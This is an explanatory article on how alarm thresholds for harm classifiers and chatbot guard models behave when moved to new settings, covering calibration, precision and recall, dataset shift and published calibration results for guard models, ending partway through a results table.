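# How Alarm Thresholds for Automated Harm Classifiers Hold Up in New Settings

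## How a harm classifier turns a score into an alarm

A harm classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful, usually from 0 to 1. The definition of harm varies, and may cover toxicity, hate speech, personal attacks or unsafe requests. News sites and social platforms use these programs to check comments and posts because they receive far more than staff can read. Chatbot companies use a newer kind, called a guard model, to check what users type and what the chatbot replies. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software raises an alarm, and decide whether an alarm deletes the post, blocks the reply, sends the item to a moderator, or adds one to a count in a research paper.

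Operators and researchers usually choose a threshold using one set of hand-labeled examples. They then reuse it on another platform, in another language, with other users, in a later year, or after the supplier has replaced the classifier. These conditions together make up a setting, and threshold transfer means using a threshold chosen in one setting in another. They can check whether the transferred threshold still works as it did before with a few measures, most of which are calculated from a table with four cells.

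### From comment to score to alarm

Talk, the Coral Project's comment software, has a plugin for toxic comments. If a reader types "You are an idiot" under a news article on a site with the plugin switched on, the plugin sends the text to Perspective API, a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

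The classifier returns a numerical score. Perspective's documentation, which a user quotes in a GitHub discussion, gives an example comment with a toxicity score of 0.8. Under the settings in Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, the software rejects a comment if its score exceeds the threshold, which is 0.8 by default. The example comment would therefore be accepted, but a site with a threshold of 0.7 would reject it. If no score arrives within 300 milliseconds, the default limit, the software skips the check.

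A guard model produces its score less directly. It is usually a language model whose instructions ask for one of two answers, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model settles on a word, it computes a raw number, a logit, for every candidate. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the logits of the two answer words into a probability and ignore the rest:

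$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

With logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", the score is 0.88. An operator who picks the more likely word is in effect using a threshold of 0.5.

Suppliers attach different meanings to the score, so a 0.8 from one service may have little in common with a 0.8 from another. According to Perspective's documentation, 0.8 means that eight in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that reading. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a data set that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section, and they argue that the scores do not correspond to the prevalence of harm, its severity or agreement among raters. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models, the score for hate or violence expresses severity, meaning how strongly the content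 matches the category. AWS's *Score definitions* warns against reading it as the model's certainty.

### Who supplies the right answers

People have to judge the same items by hand to check whether a classifier's alarms are correct. Their judgments produce the human label, which researchers treat as the correct answer when they test the classifier. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, document the whole process for a classifier of personal attacks on the discussion pages of English Wikipedia. They hired crowd workers online and asked them whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. Workers first had to pass a ten-question test. The researchers then mixed more test questions in with the real ones and removed anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 70 per cent. At least ten people judged every comment.

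The ten judgements then have to be combined into one label. Under majority vote, a comment that seven of ten raters call an attack gets the same label as one that all ten call an attack. Using the share of raters as the label, 0.7 for the first comment and 1.0 for the second, preserves the difference. The choice of label changes what the classifier's score means. A classifier trained on majority labels estimates the probability that most raters would call a comment an attack, while one trained on shares estimates the fraction of raters who would.

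Some studies use fewer than ten raters per comment. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) used one paid annotator, who labelled about 600 comments an hour. In a check of 100 of those comments, a second person agreed on 96. Raters also work from written instructions, which may differ from the published definition. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to drive someone out of the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that, under the instructions, raters could label a comment toxic if it met either condition alone.

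Wulczyn and colleagues set their threshold at 0.425. At that point the classifier caught 63 per cent of the attacks, 63 per cent of its alarms were correct, and it raised an alarm on 0.34 per cent of the harmless comments.

### Recall, precision and the rest

An invented example makes those three figures easier to tell apart. Raters have labelled 1,000 items as harmful and 9,000 as harmless, and the classifier raises an alarm on 900 of the harmful items and 180 of the harmless ones.

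| | Harmful by human label | Harmless by human label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 900 | 180 | 1,080 |
| No alarm | 100 | 8,820 | 8,920 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful items that raise an alarm, here 900 of 1,000, or 0.90. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that raise one, here 180 of 9,000, or 0.02. Together, these two rates are the operating point. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 900 of 1,080, or 0.83. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all items that are harmful, here 10 per cent, and is a property of the setting, not the classifier. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single column of the table, but precision uses both columns, so it changes with the base rate even when the operating point stays the same. Plain accuracy here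 is 97 per cent, which is less impressive than it sounds because a program that never raised an alarm would reach 90 per cent.

All these measures except the base rate depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. AUROC is easier to understand as the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. The table contains 9 million such pairs (1,000 times 9,000). In 88.2 per cent of them, the harmful item raised an alarm and the harmless one did not, so the harmful item scored higher. In 0.2 per cent, the reverse happened. In the remaining 11.6 per cent, both items fall on the same side of the threshold, so the counts don't show which scored higher. The AUROC therefore lies between 0.882 and 0.998, and one table cannot narrow it further.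 An AUROC also doesn't determine the recall at any particular threshold. The full curve keeps all the information about performance, which *Cost Curves* (2006) cites as an advantage over single-number summaries, while the area discards most of it.

### Calibration

A classifier can rank items well and still produce scores that are wrong as probabilities. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) gives an example of how to test calibration, which is to gather items that all score 0.8 and check whether 80 per cent of them are harmful. Repeating this at every score gives a calibration curve, with the score along the bottom and the share of harmful items up the side. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, the curve is a straight diagonal. The scores overstate harm where the curve falls below the diagonal and understate it where the curve rises above. Since few items share exactly the same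 score, researchers usually sort scores into bins and plot one point per bin.

Expected calibration error (ECE) squeezes the curve into one number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual formula:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n$ items fall into $M$ bins of equal width, $B_m$ is the set of items in bin $m$, acc is the share of those items that the classifier labeled correctly, and conf is their average confidence. Confidence is the probability of the predicted class, so a harm score of 0.05 counts as "harmless" with confidence 0.95. A second version, which matches the calibration curve described above, replaces acc with the share of harmful items and conf with the average harm score.

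The two versions of ECE can differ considerably. Suppose every alarm in the table scored 0.95 and every other item 0.05. The harmful share was 83 per cent among the alarms, 0.117 below their score, and 1.1 per cent among the other items, 0.039 below theirs. Weighting these gaps by the number of items gives an ECE of 0.047 for the harm version. In the confidence version, all 10,000 items have confidence 0.95 and fall in one bin. Since 97.2 per cent of the decisions are right, the ECE is only 0.022. The scores overstate harm in both groups, but confidence is too high for the alarms and too low for the other items, so the errors partly cancel. In both versions, the 8,920 items that raised no alarm dominate the average, so a low ECE is weak evidence about the scores near the threshold.

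Recalibration here means fitting a new map from scores to probabilities, which requires labelled data. Guo and colleagues describe the three common maps. Platt scaling takes the logit $z$ of an item and returns $\sigma(az+b)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is an S-shaped curve and $a$ and $b$ are chosen to make the observed labels most probable. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the steps that minimise the squared distance to the labels. Temperature scaling has a single adjustable number, $T$, and returns $\sigma(z/T)$ in the two-class case, which is Platt scaling with $b$ fixed at zero. A temperature of 2 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75 and a score of 0.1 into 0.25. A score of 0.5 does not change at any temperature, so temperature scaling cannot correct a classifier whose scores are all too high.

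None of these maps reverses the order of two items, provided $a$ is positive, though isotonic regression can give neighbouring scores the same value. They can still change which items raise an alarm if the threshold stays fixed. For example, an item that scores 0.9 is above a threshold of 0.8, but falls below it if temperature scaling lowers the score to 0.75. Guo and colleagues assume that the data used to fit the map come from the same distribution as the data it will be applied to, which may not hold in a new setting.

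### Four ways to choose a threshold

The easiest way to set a threshold is to use the supplier's number, such as Talk's default of 0.8. When a user asks for a cut-off in the GitHub discussion, the reply suggests starting at 0.7 and adds that the right value depends on how much of each error the user can tolerate. Hartmann and colleagues find that researchers often applied ad hoc cut-offs such as 0.7 to Perspective scores without reporting them, and that the existing guidance was based on particular text collections and tasks. Some suppliers decline to give one number for everything. Unitary, which sells moderation software, describes its scores as uncalibrated in *How to select thresholds* and advises customers to set a separate threshold for each class of content, using labelled data that represent their own use.

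Many developers use a labelled test set to pick the threshold with the best F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals twice the number of correct alarms divided by the sum of all alarms and all harmful items. In the table, that is 1,800 / 2,080, or 0.87. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that if the scores are calibrated, the best threshold is half the best F1. Raising an alarm on one more item, whose chance of being harmful is $s$, adds $2s$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if $2s$ is larger than the current F1. If 0.87 were the best F1 available, the threshold would be about 0.43. It can never exceed 0.5, because F1 cannot exceed 1.

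When the threshold is set to maximize F1, whether an item raises an alarm depends, awkwardly, on the other items in its batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a 10 per cent chance of being harmful raises an alarm if it is the likeliest in its batch. If the batch also contains a great many items at 50 per cent, the best F1 is close to 2/3, the threshold rises to 1/3, and the same item no longer raises an alarm. Wulczyn and colleagues used a related rule, choosing the threshold at which false alarms and missed attacks are equal in number, so that the number of alarms matches the number of attacks. That threshold need not be the one that maximizes F1.

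Where false alarms are the main worry, an operator can set a limit on the false-positive rate. To hold it at 2 per cent, the operator sorts the 9,000 harmless items by score and places the threshold just below the 180th highest, which is the 98th percentile of the harmless scores. This requires no harmful examples, which is convenient when harm is rare. Recall then depends on how many harmful items score above the threshold. Because the limit is a rate, the number of false alarms grows with volume, and at 10 million harmless items a day, 2 per cent means 200,000 false alarms.

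The remaining method starts from what each error costs. If an item is harmful with probability $p$, an alarm risks a cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, with $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm, and silence risks $p\,C_{FN}$, with $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice once $p$ reaches

$$t^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

which is the rule that Elkan (2001) derives in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, in the case where correct decisions cost nothing. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, and it makes sense to act on items that are probably harmless. Read backwards, a threshold of 0.8 implies that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, which few of the people who accept 0.8 as a default can have decided. Unlike the F1 rule, this one takes no account of the rest of the batch. But it needs true probabilities. For classifiers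 that rank well and produce probabilities that are too extreme, Elkan advises finding the equivalent cut-off by experiment.

### What can change, and what can fail

A threshold is a fixed number, but nearly everything that affects how well it works can change. Languages, dialects, topics, slang and post length differ between platforms and over time. Length can matter because, as Hartmann and colleagues note, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text. The raters, their instructions, the policy behind them and the software may also change. The base rate can vary widely even within one site. Wulczyn and colleagues found attacks in 0.9 per cent of randomly drawn Wikipedia comments, but in 16.9 per cent of comments that users wrote around the time moderators blocked them for personal attacks.

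People who report that a classifier "works" in a new setting may mean different things. They may mean that the ranking holds, so harmful items still score above harmless ones about as often and AUROC is about the same. Or they may mean that the operating point holds, so the old threshold still gives roughly the old recall and false-positive rate. The ranking can hold even when the operating point does not. For example, if every score in the new setting were rescaled with a temperature of 2, the order of the items and the AUROC would stay the same, but every item that used to score between 0.8 and 0.94 would fall below a threshold of 0.8.

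The third is that the label still stands for harm, which agreement between the classifier and raters can't show. Hartmann and colleagues borrow a distinction from the social sciences between a concept, which is broad and often contested, a construct, which is an explicit definition of the concept, and the instrument that measures the construct. In a new setting, a classifier may still reproduce a label for rudeness, with its ranking and operating point intact, when the operator is worried about threats in polite language. A recall of 0.90 then means that the software catches 90 per cent of the rude comments, but it doesn't measure how many of the polite threats are caught.

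## What must stay the same for a threshold to carry over

An operator who measured a recall of 0.90 on one platform can count on 0.90 on another only if certain things are the same on both. To pin down which, write $x$ for the content of an item, $y$ for its human label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), $s(x)$ for its score and $t$ for the threshold. A setting then amounts to a joint distribution $P(x,y)$, which records how often each kind of content occurs with each label. It splits in two ways:

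$$P(x,y) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

The left-hand split consists of the base rate and the content of each class, meaning what harmful items and harmless items look like. The right-hand split consists of the overall mix of content and the chance that raters call a given piece of content harmful. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define the main kinds of shift by which of these factors changes. With $P$ for the old setting, where the operator chose the threshold, and $Q$ for the new one, the definitions are:

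| Shift | Same in both settings | Different | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | $P(x\mid y)=Q(x\mid y)$ | $P(y)\neq Q(y)$ | Abuse doubles during an election, but abusive posts read as they did before |
| Covariate shift | $P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)$ | $P(x)\neq Q(x)$ | A gaming forum has more trash talk than a news site, and raters judge each remark as they would anywhere |
| Concept shift | $P(x)=Q(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)\neq Q(y\mid x)$ | After a policy revision, raters label a slogan hateful that they used to pass |

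Moreno-Torres and colleagues say the choice between label shift and covariate shift depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. In medical diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so an epidemic can change how many people are ill without changing the symptoms of the disease. In credit card fraud, they say, the user's behaviour determines the label. Wu and Resnick think many social media labels are like the fraud case, because a writer's words cause readers to see a message as toxic or not. This view is hard to dispute when raters produce the label by reading the post. It is less clearly right when "harmful" means "written as part of a harassment campaign", since the campaign exists before the post and shapes its wording.

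The names are not quite standard. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also use "concept shift" for cases where harmful content changes form while its base rate stays constant, such as when harassers adopt a new code word. Under the table's definitions, this is covariate shift if raters would have judged the code word harmful all along.

### A change in the base rate alone

In symbols, recall is $R = P(s(x)>t \mid y=1)$ and the false-positive rate is $F = P(s(x)>t \mid y=0)$. Neither contains the base rate, $\pi$, so under label shift both stay put and only precision moves:

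$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

With a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, 100,000 items give these results:

| Base rate | Harmful items | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly everything is harmless in all three rows, while the number of correct alarms falls in proportion to the harm. To get 83 per cent precision at a base rate of 0.1 per cent with the same recall, the operator would need a false-positive rate of about 0.018 per cent, roughly a hundredth of the original. Alarm counts are also a misleading measure of harm, since harm falls a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom while alarms fall only fivefold.

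Precision can rise for the same reason. Attacks made up 16.9 per cent of the comments that Wulczyn and colleagues collected from around the time of a block, but only 0.9 per cent of random Wikipedia comments. If the two sets differed in no other way, which is doubtful, the same threshold would have had a precision of about 97 per cent on the comments from around a block, compared with 63 per cent on the random ones, with no improvement in the software.

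A lower base rate cannot explain a fall in recall at a fixed threshold. If an audit finds that recall has fallen from 0.90 to 0.70, and the drop is too large to be sampling error, then the harmful items differ in content, raters are applying a different standard, or the supplier has changed the classifier.

The condition is stricter than it looks, because "harmful" usually covers several kinds of content. Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of slurs and 50 per cent of veiled threats. If nine in ten harmful posts are slurs and the rest are veiled threats, its recall is about 90 per cent. If the two are equally common, recall is about 73 per cent. The classifier scores each post the same way in both cases, but the mix of harmful posts has changed, so this is no longer pure label shift.

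### Moving a probability to a new base rate

Label shift leaves recall alone but changes what a score means as a probability. Bayes' rule shows why, most simply when written in odds:

$$\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid y=1)}{P(x\mid y=0)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often this content occurs among harmful items than among harmless ones. It is the same in both settings under label shift. To move a probability $p$ from base rate $b$ to base rate $b'$, one divides out the old base-rate odds and multiplies in the new ones:

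$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give an equivalent formula for any number of classes and already call it well known. Elkan proves the two-class version and points out that it needs only the ratio of the two likelihoods, so nobody has to estimate how common the content is within either class.

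Hartmann and colleagues describe a reference set for Perspective in which half the comments are toxic. If the scores are accurate probabilities on that set, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a comment is toxic. On a site where 2 per cent of comments are toxic, the base-rate odds are 2 to 98, so the odds for the same comment are 4 × 2/98, or 0.082, and the probability is about 7.5 per cent. A score of 0.5 becomes 2 per cent, and a comment would need to score 0.98 to have an even chance of being toxic. The calculation also assumes that the site differs from the reference set only in its base rate. Neither assumption is certain, so the 7.5 per cent is only a rough estimate. The direction of the change is consistent with Wu and Resnick's labelled comments from three platforms, where fewer than half of the comments scoring 0.5 were toxic.

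Saerens and colleagues tried the formula on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on two equally common classes, then tested it where one class made up 10 per cent of cases. The unadjusted network classified 90.1 per cent of cases correctly, barely better than the 90 per cent it would have got by always predicting the common class. Adjusting its outputs using the formula and the true base rate raised accuracy to 94.0 per cent.

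Some fields avoid the problem by keeping the base rate out of the score. In speaker verification, where software judges whether two recordings come from the same person, developers usually don't know the base rate when they train the classifier. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), they generally train it to output the likelihood ratio. The user can then multiply this ratio by whatever base-rate odds apply.

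The odds formula can stay correct even when recall changes. It still gives correct probabilities under "invariant density ratio", a condition weaker than label shift that is described in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017). Under this condition, the content of both classes may change, as long as the likelihood ratio of each piece of content stays the same. Recall can still fall, because harmful posts may now include more of the ambiguous content that always scored low.

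### The right threshold moves when harm gets rarer

The cost-based rule has a more general form, in which correct decisions can cost something too. With $C_{TP}$ and $C_{TN}$ as the costs of a correct alarm and of correct silence, an alarm is the cheaper choice when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} + p\,C_{TP} \;\le\; (1-p)\,C_{TN} + p\,C_{FN}$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives Elkan's threshold:

$$t^* = \frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{(C_{FP}-C_{TN}) + (C_{FN}-C_{TP})}$$

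Suppose every alarm costs one unit of a moderator's time, whether it is right or wrong, and a miss costs four. Then $t^*$ is 1/(1+3), or 0.25. Ignoring the cost of correct alarms would give 0.20.

The base rate doesn't appear in this formula, so the probability at which an alarm is worth raising stays the same when harm gets rarer, but the score that corresponds to it rises. For scores fitted on an even split and used at a base rate of 2 per cent, the odds formula multiplies the required odds by 49. A threshold of 0.5 on the true probability becomes 0.98 on the score, and a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.94. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) quotes the general rule for a change in the opposite direction, which is that raising a class's assumed base rate moves the boundary so that more cases fall into that class.

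When harmful items are rarer, the best threshold is higher and recall is lower. Suppose raw scores, on an unbounded scale such as the logit, form two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless items and 2 for harmful ones. If the classes are equally common and both errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 1, halfway between the centres, which gives a recall of 84 per cent and a false-positive rate of 16 per cent. The likelihood ratio at score $s$ is $e^{2s-2}$. At a base rate of 2 per cent, it has to reach 49 to justify an alarm, which raises the threshold to 2.95 and lowers recall to 17 per cent.

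The new threshold is better if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, as assumed here, even though its recall is only 17 per cent. Among 10,000 items, 200 of them harmful, the old threshold would miss 32 and raise 1,555 false alarms, while the new one would miss about 166 and raise 16. An operator who finds that recall intolerable thinks a miss is worse than a false alarm. If it is nine times as bad, the best threshold at the same base rate is 1.85, which gives a recall of 56 per cent and a false-positive rate of about 3 per cent. A drop in recall after recalibrating a classifier for rarer harm may therefore be the intended result.

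### A change in content or in judgement

Covariate shift and concept shift can each move recall without anyone touching the threshold. Write $\eta(x)$ for the chance that raters label content $x$ harmful. Recall in the new setting is

$$R_Q = \frac{\sum_{x:\,s(x)>t} Q(x)\,\eta(x)}{\sum_{x} Q(x)\,\eta(x)}$$

Covariate shift changes the weights $Q(x)$, and concept shift changes $\eta(x)$. An invented forum with three kinds of post shows the effects. At the operator's threshold, only open insults raise an alarm. Raters never label ordinary posts harmful.

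| Per 1,000 posts | Old setting | After covariate shift | After concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 100 (90% harmful) | 20 (90% harmful) | 100 (50% harmful) |
| Coded remarks | 20 (60% harmful) | 100 (60% harmful) | 20 (100% harmful) |
| Ordinary posts | 880 | 880 | 880 |
| Recall | 88% | 23% | 71% |
| False-positive rate | 1.1% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 50% |

In the covariate case, users have moved from open insults to coded remarks, and the classifier now misses most of the harm. Precision is still 90 per cent, so a moderator who reviews only the alarms might notice that there are fewer of them but would see nothing else wrong. Precision stays constant only because a single kind of post raises alarms. If posts quoting insults that the user had received also raised alarms, for example, and their share of all posts changed, precision would change too.

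*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes global covariate shift, which affects the entire population, from local covariate shift, which affects only certain regions of it. The effect of a local shift on a fixed threshold's performance depends heavily on where the shift occurs. For example, adding many harmless recipes and match reports that all score near zero lowers the false-positive rate but does not affect recall.

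After the concept shift in the example, raters label half the insults harmless and every coded remark harmful. The posts and their scores have not changed, so the classifier still raises 100 alarms per 1,000 posts. An operator who monitors scores without collecting new labels cannot detect the shift.

A cost-based threshold is safe under covariate shift if the classifier outputs the true $\eta(x)$, because each post's chance of being harmful stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example of covariate shift that seems to contradict this, but it doesn't meet their own definition. They move the centre of one class's bell curve from 1.5 to 0.5 and show that the best boundary moves. Shifting one class in this way also changes the chance of each label at a given point. If $\eta(x)$ had stayed fixed, the best boundary would not have moved.

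### Ranking failures and threshold failures

Two classifiers can lose the same amount of recall for different reasons, and only one of the losses may be easy to repair. In the earlier bell-curve example, harmless scores are centred on 0 and harmful scores on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the operator caps the false-positive rate at 1 per cent, the threshold is 2.33 and recall is 37 per cent. The AUROC depends only on the distance between the centres, here 2, and equals $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) = 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

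| Threshold 2.33 | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old setting | 37% | 1.0% | 0.92 | 27% |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 20% | 0.2% | 0.92 | 47% |
| Only harmful scores fall by 0.5 | 20% | 1.0% | 0.86 | 17% |

When all scores fall by the same amount, the ranking of items does not change and only the threshold is wrong. Lowering it to 1.83 restores the old recall and false-positive rate exactly. Such a drop could happen if a supplier released a version that scores everything a little lower. At the old threshold, recall would nearly halve and precision would rise, but the AUROC would stay the same and so would not reveal the problem.

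When only the scores of harmful content fall, the two classes overlap more, and no threshold restores both rates. Lowering the threshold to 1.83 brings recall back to 37 per cent, but the false-positive rate rises to 3.4 per cent, more than three times the cap. This could happen if harassers disguise their wording, or if the classifier performs poorly in a new language. The operator would have to get a better classifier or accept a worse trade-off between recall and false positives.

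The AUROC can also fall without affecting the alarms. If harmful posts that already scored below the threshold score even lower, more harmless posts will outrank them, but the same posts will raise alarms as before.

### Two rival assumptions

Wu and Resnick study how to estimate the share of harmful items in a large collection when the only labels come from a small sample of an earlier collection. Something measured on the old collection has to carry over to the new one. The two candidates they set out are the calibration curve, $P(y=1\mid s)$, and the pair of score distributions within each class, $P(s\mid y)$. If the base rate changes while the score distributions stay fixed, then by the odds formula every point on the calibration curve strictly between 0 and 1 moves, so the two generally can't both be stable.

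What must stay the same depends on how the operator chose the threshold. A threshold set to cap the false-positive rate carries over if the score distribution for harmless inputs is stable, even if the distribution for harmful inputs changes. A threshold chosen by weighing false alarms against missed harms requires the calibration curve to be stable around the point where it reaches $t^*$. A threshold that maximises F1 is more fragile because it depends on the base rate and both score distributions.

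Label shift leaves the score distribution within each class unchanged, because the score depends only on content and the content of harmful and harmless items stays the same. Wu and Resnick show that covariate shift does not guarantee a stable calibration curve, because very different posts can receive the same score. Suppose two kinds of post both score 0.6, and raters label 90 per cent of the first kind harmful and 30 per cent of the second. If the kinds are equally common, 60 per cent of the posts at that score are harmful. If the second kind becomes three times as common as the first, the figure falls to 45 per cent, even though raters would still label each post the same way.

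Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, shows that under covariate shift the calibration curve is stable in every new setting whose content could also have occurred in the old one if and only if the score is "sufficient". A score is sufficient if knowing it tells you as much about the chance of harm as knowing the full content. Hardly any real classifier can meet that standard. For example, because of Perspective's 501-character limit, two long comments with the same opening got the same score even if one ended in a threat. The calibration curve may still be stable between two particular settings, but covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee it.

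Turning a score into an alarm discards information, so precision can change even if the calibration curve is stable. In an example from Tasche, harmless scores centre on 0 and harmful scores on 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1 and a base rate of 30 per cent. Scores in the new setting are much higher, centred on 2.5, but the chance of harm at each score is unchanged. With a threshold of 1, precision is 65 per cent in the old setting and about 82 per cent in the new one, because more of the alarms now lie far above the threshold. Someone who assumed that precision and the share of harm among items that raised no alarm had both stayed the same would estimate the new base rate at 60 per cent, when it is actually about 76 per cent.

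### What the wrong assumption costs

Wu and Resnick tested both assumptions on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They generated scores and labels directly, without any text, for an old and a new collection of 20,000 items each. In half the simulations, they held the score distributions within each class fixed and raised the share of harmful items from 20 to 60 per cent. In the other half, they held the calibration curve fixed and made high scores more common. In each half, they simulated a strong classifier, which separated the classes well, and a weak one, whose scores overlapped heavily between classes or carried little information.

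For each case, they labelled up to 200 items from each tenth of the score range in the old collection and fitted a calibration curve by Platt scaling. They then estimated the harmful share of the new collection in two ways. The first assumes a stable calibration curve, so they used the curve to convert each new score to a chance of harm and averaged the results. The second assumes stable score distributions for harmful and harmless items, so they mixed the two distributions at every possible base rate and chose the rate whose mixture was closest to the new scores.

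| What was really stable | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming stable score distributions | Estimate assuming a stable calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33% | 98% | 33% |

Even the weak classifier gives a good estimate under the right assumption, but under the wrong one it puts the share at 24 per cent when the true figure is 60, and at 98 per cent when the true figure is 33. Repeating the sampling doesn't expose the error. In the first case, 95 per cent of the estimates from 1,000 repetitions fell between 22.6 and 25.7 per cent, so a researcher would have had a narrow interval far from the true share.

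The odds formula explains the 24 per cent. A rise in the base rate from 20 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds of harm at every score by six. At a score where 30 per cent of items used to be harmful, 72 per cent now are, but the old calibration curve still gives 30. The strong classifier is less affected because it leaves few items in the middle of the range. An item with a 95 per cent chance of being harmful moves only to 99 per cent.

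The 98 per cent has a different cause. Harmful and harmless items had almost the same distribution of scores in that simulation, because the chance of harm rose only from about 27 per cent at the lowest score to 38 per cent at the highest. (These figures correct a reversed sign in the paper's formula. The true shares that Wu and Resnick report fit only the corrected version.) When high scores became much more common for an unrelated reason, no plausible mixture of the two distributions could reproduce the change, and the closest fit consisted almost entirely of harmful items.

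Wu and Resnick conclude that a more accurate classifier is less sensitive to a wrong assumption. The simulations support this, though an estimate of 53 per cent when the true figure is 60 is still a sizeable error, and the strong classifiers simulated separate the classes better than one could expect for coded or ironic abuse. An estimate from a fixed calibration curve cannot go outside the curve's range, so it understates large changes, while an estimate from fixed score distributions exaggerates changes and can reach 0 or 100 per cent. In Wu and Resnick's own measurements on three platforms, the choice of method mattered more than sampling error.

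Scores from the new setting usually can't show which assumption is right. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that data without labels from the new setting cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Both explanations fit whenever some mixture of the old harmful and harmless content reproduces the new content. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* points out that the two kinds of shift can also coincide. The odds formula shows that this happens only where the content determines the label with certainty, because a change of base rate leaves a probability unchanged only if it is 0 or 1. Real changes may also combine several kinds of shift. When $P(x)$ and $P(y\mid x)$ both change freely, Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider the problem currently "impossible to solve".

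Wu and Resnick suggest labelling a second sample from the new setting and checking which property held. This takes many labels when harm is rare. At a base rate of 0.5 per cent, a random sample needs about 20,000 items to contain 100 harmful ones. Even then, a measured recall of 0.90 is uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

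## Controlled tests of a fixed threshold on new data

Labelling a fresh sample from every new setting is expensive, so researchers often test transfer on existing labelled data sets. They keep the classifier fixed, change the data, and compare the results. Some also keep the threshold fixed and report the operating point in both settings. Others report only calibration error or F1, which doesn't show whether a new threshold would have restored the lost performance.

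### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

In 2024, Liu and colleagues ran nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks. All nine judged chatbot replies, and six also judged users' prompts. The researchers reduced each benchmark's own labels to safe or unsafe and used a threshold of 0.5. They measured calibration with the confidence version of expected calibration error (ECE). The guards' average ECE ranged from 14.4 to 28.5 per cent on prompts and from 11.4 to 28.0 per cent on replies. These figures describe guards from 2023 and 2024.

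| Guard model | Average ECE on prompts | Lowest and highest benchmark | Average after temperature scaling | Average after contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 9.0%, 68.1% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 12.2%, 34.7% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 7.6%, 33.4% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 22.7% | 8.0%, 50.5% | 22.8% | 21.7% |
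| Aegis Guard Permissive | 22.0% | 8.2%, 59.4% | 21.7% | 21.8% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 4.4%, 33.8% | 14.0% | 24.1% |

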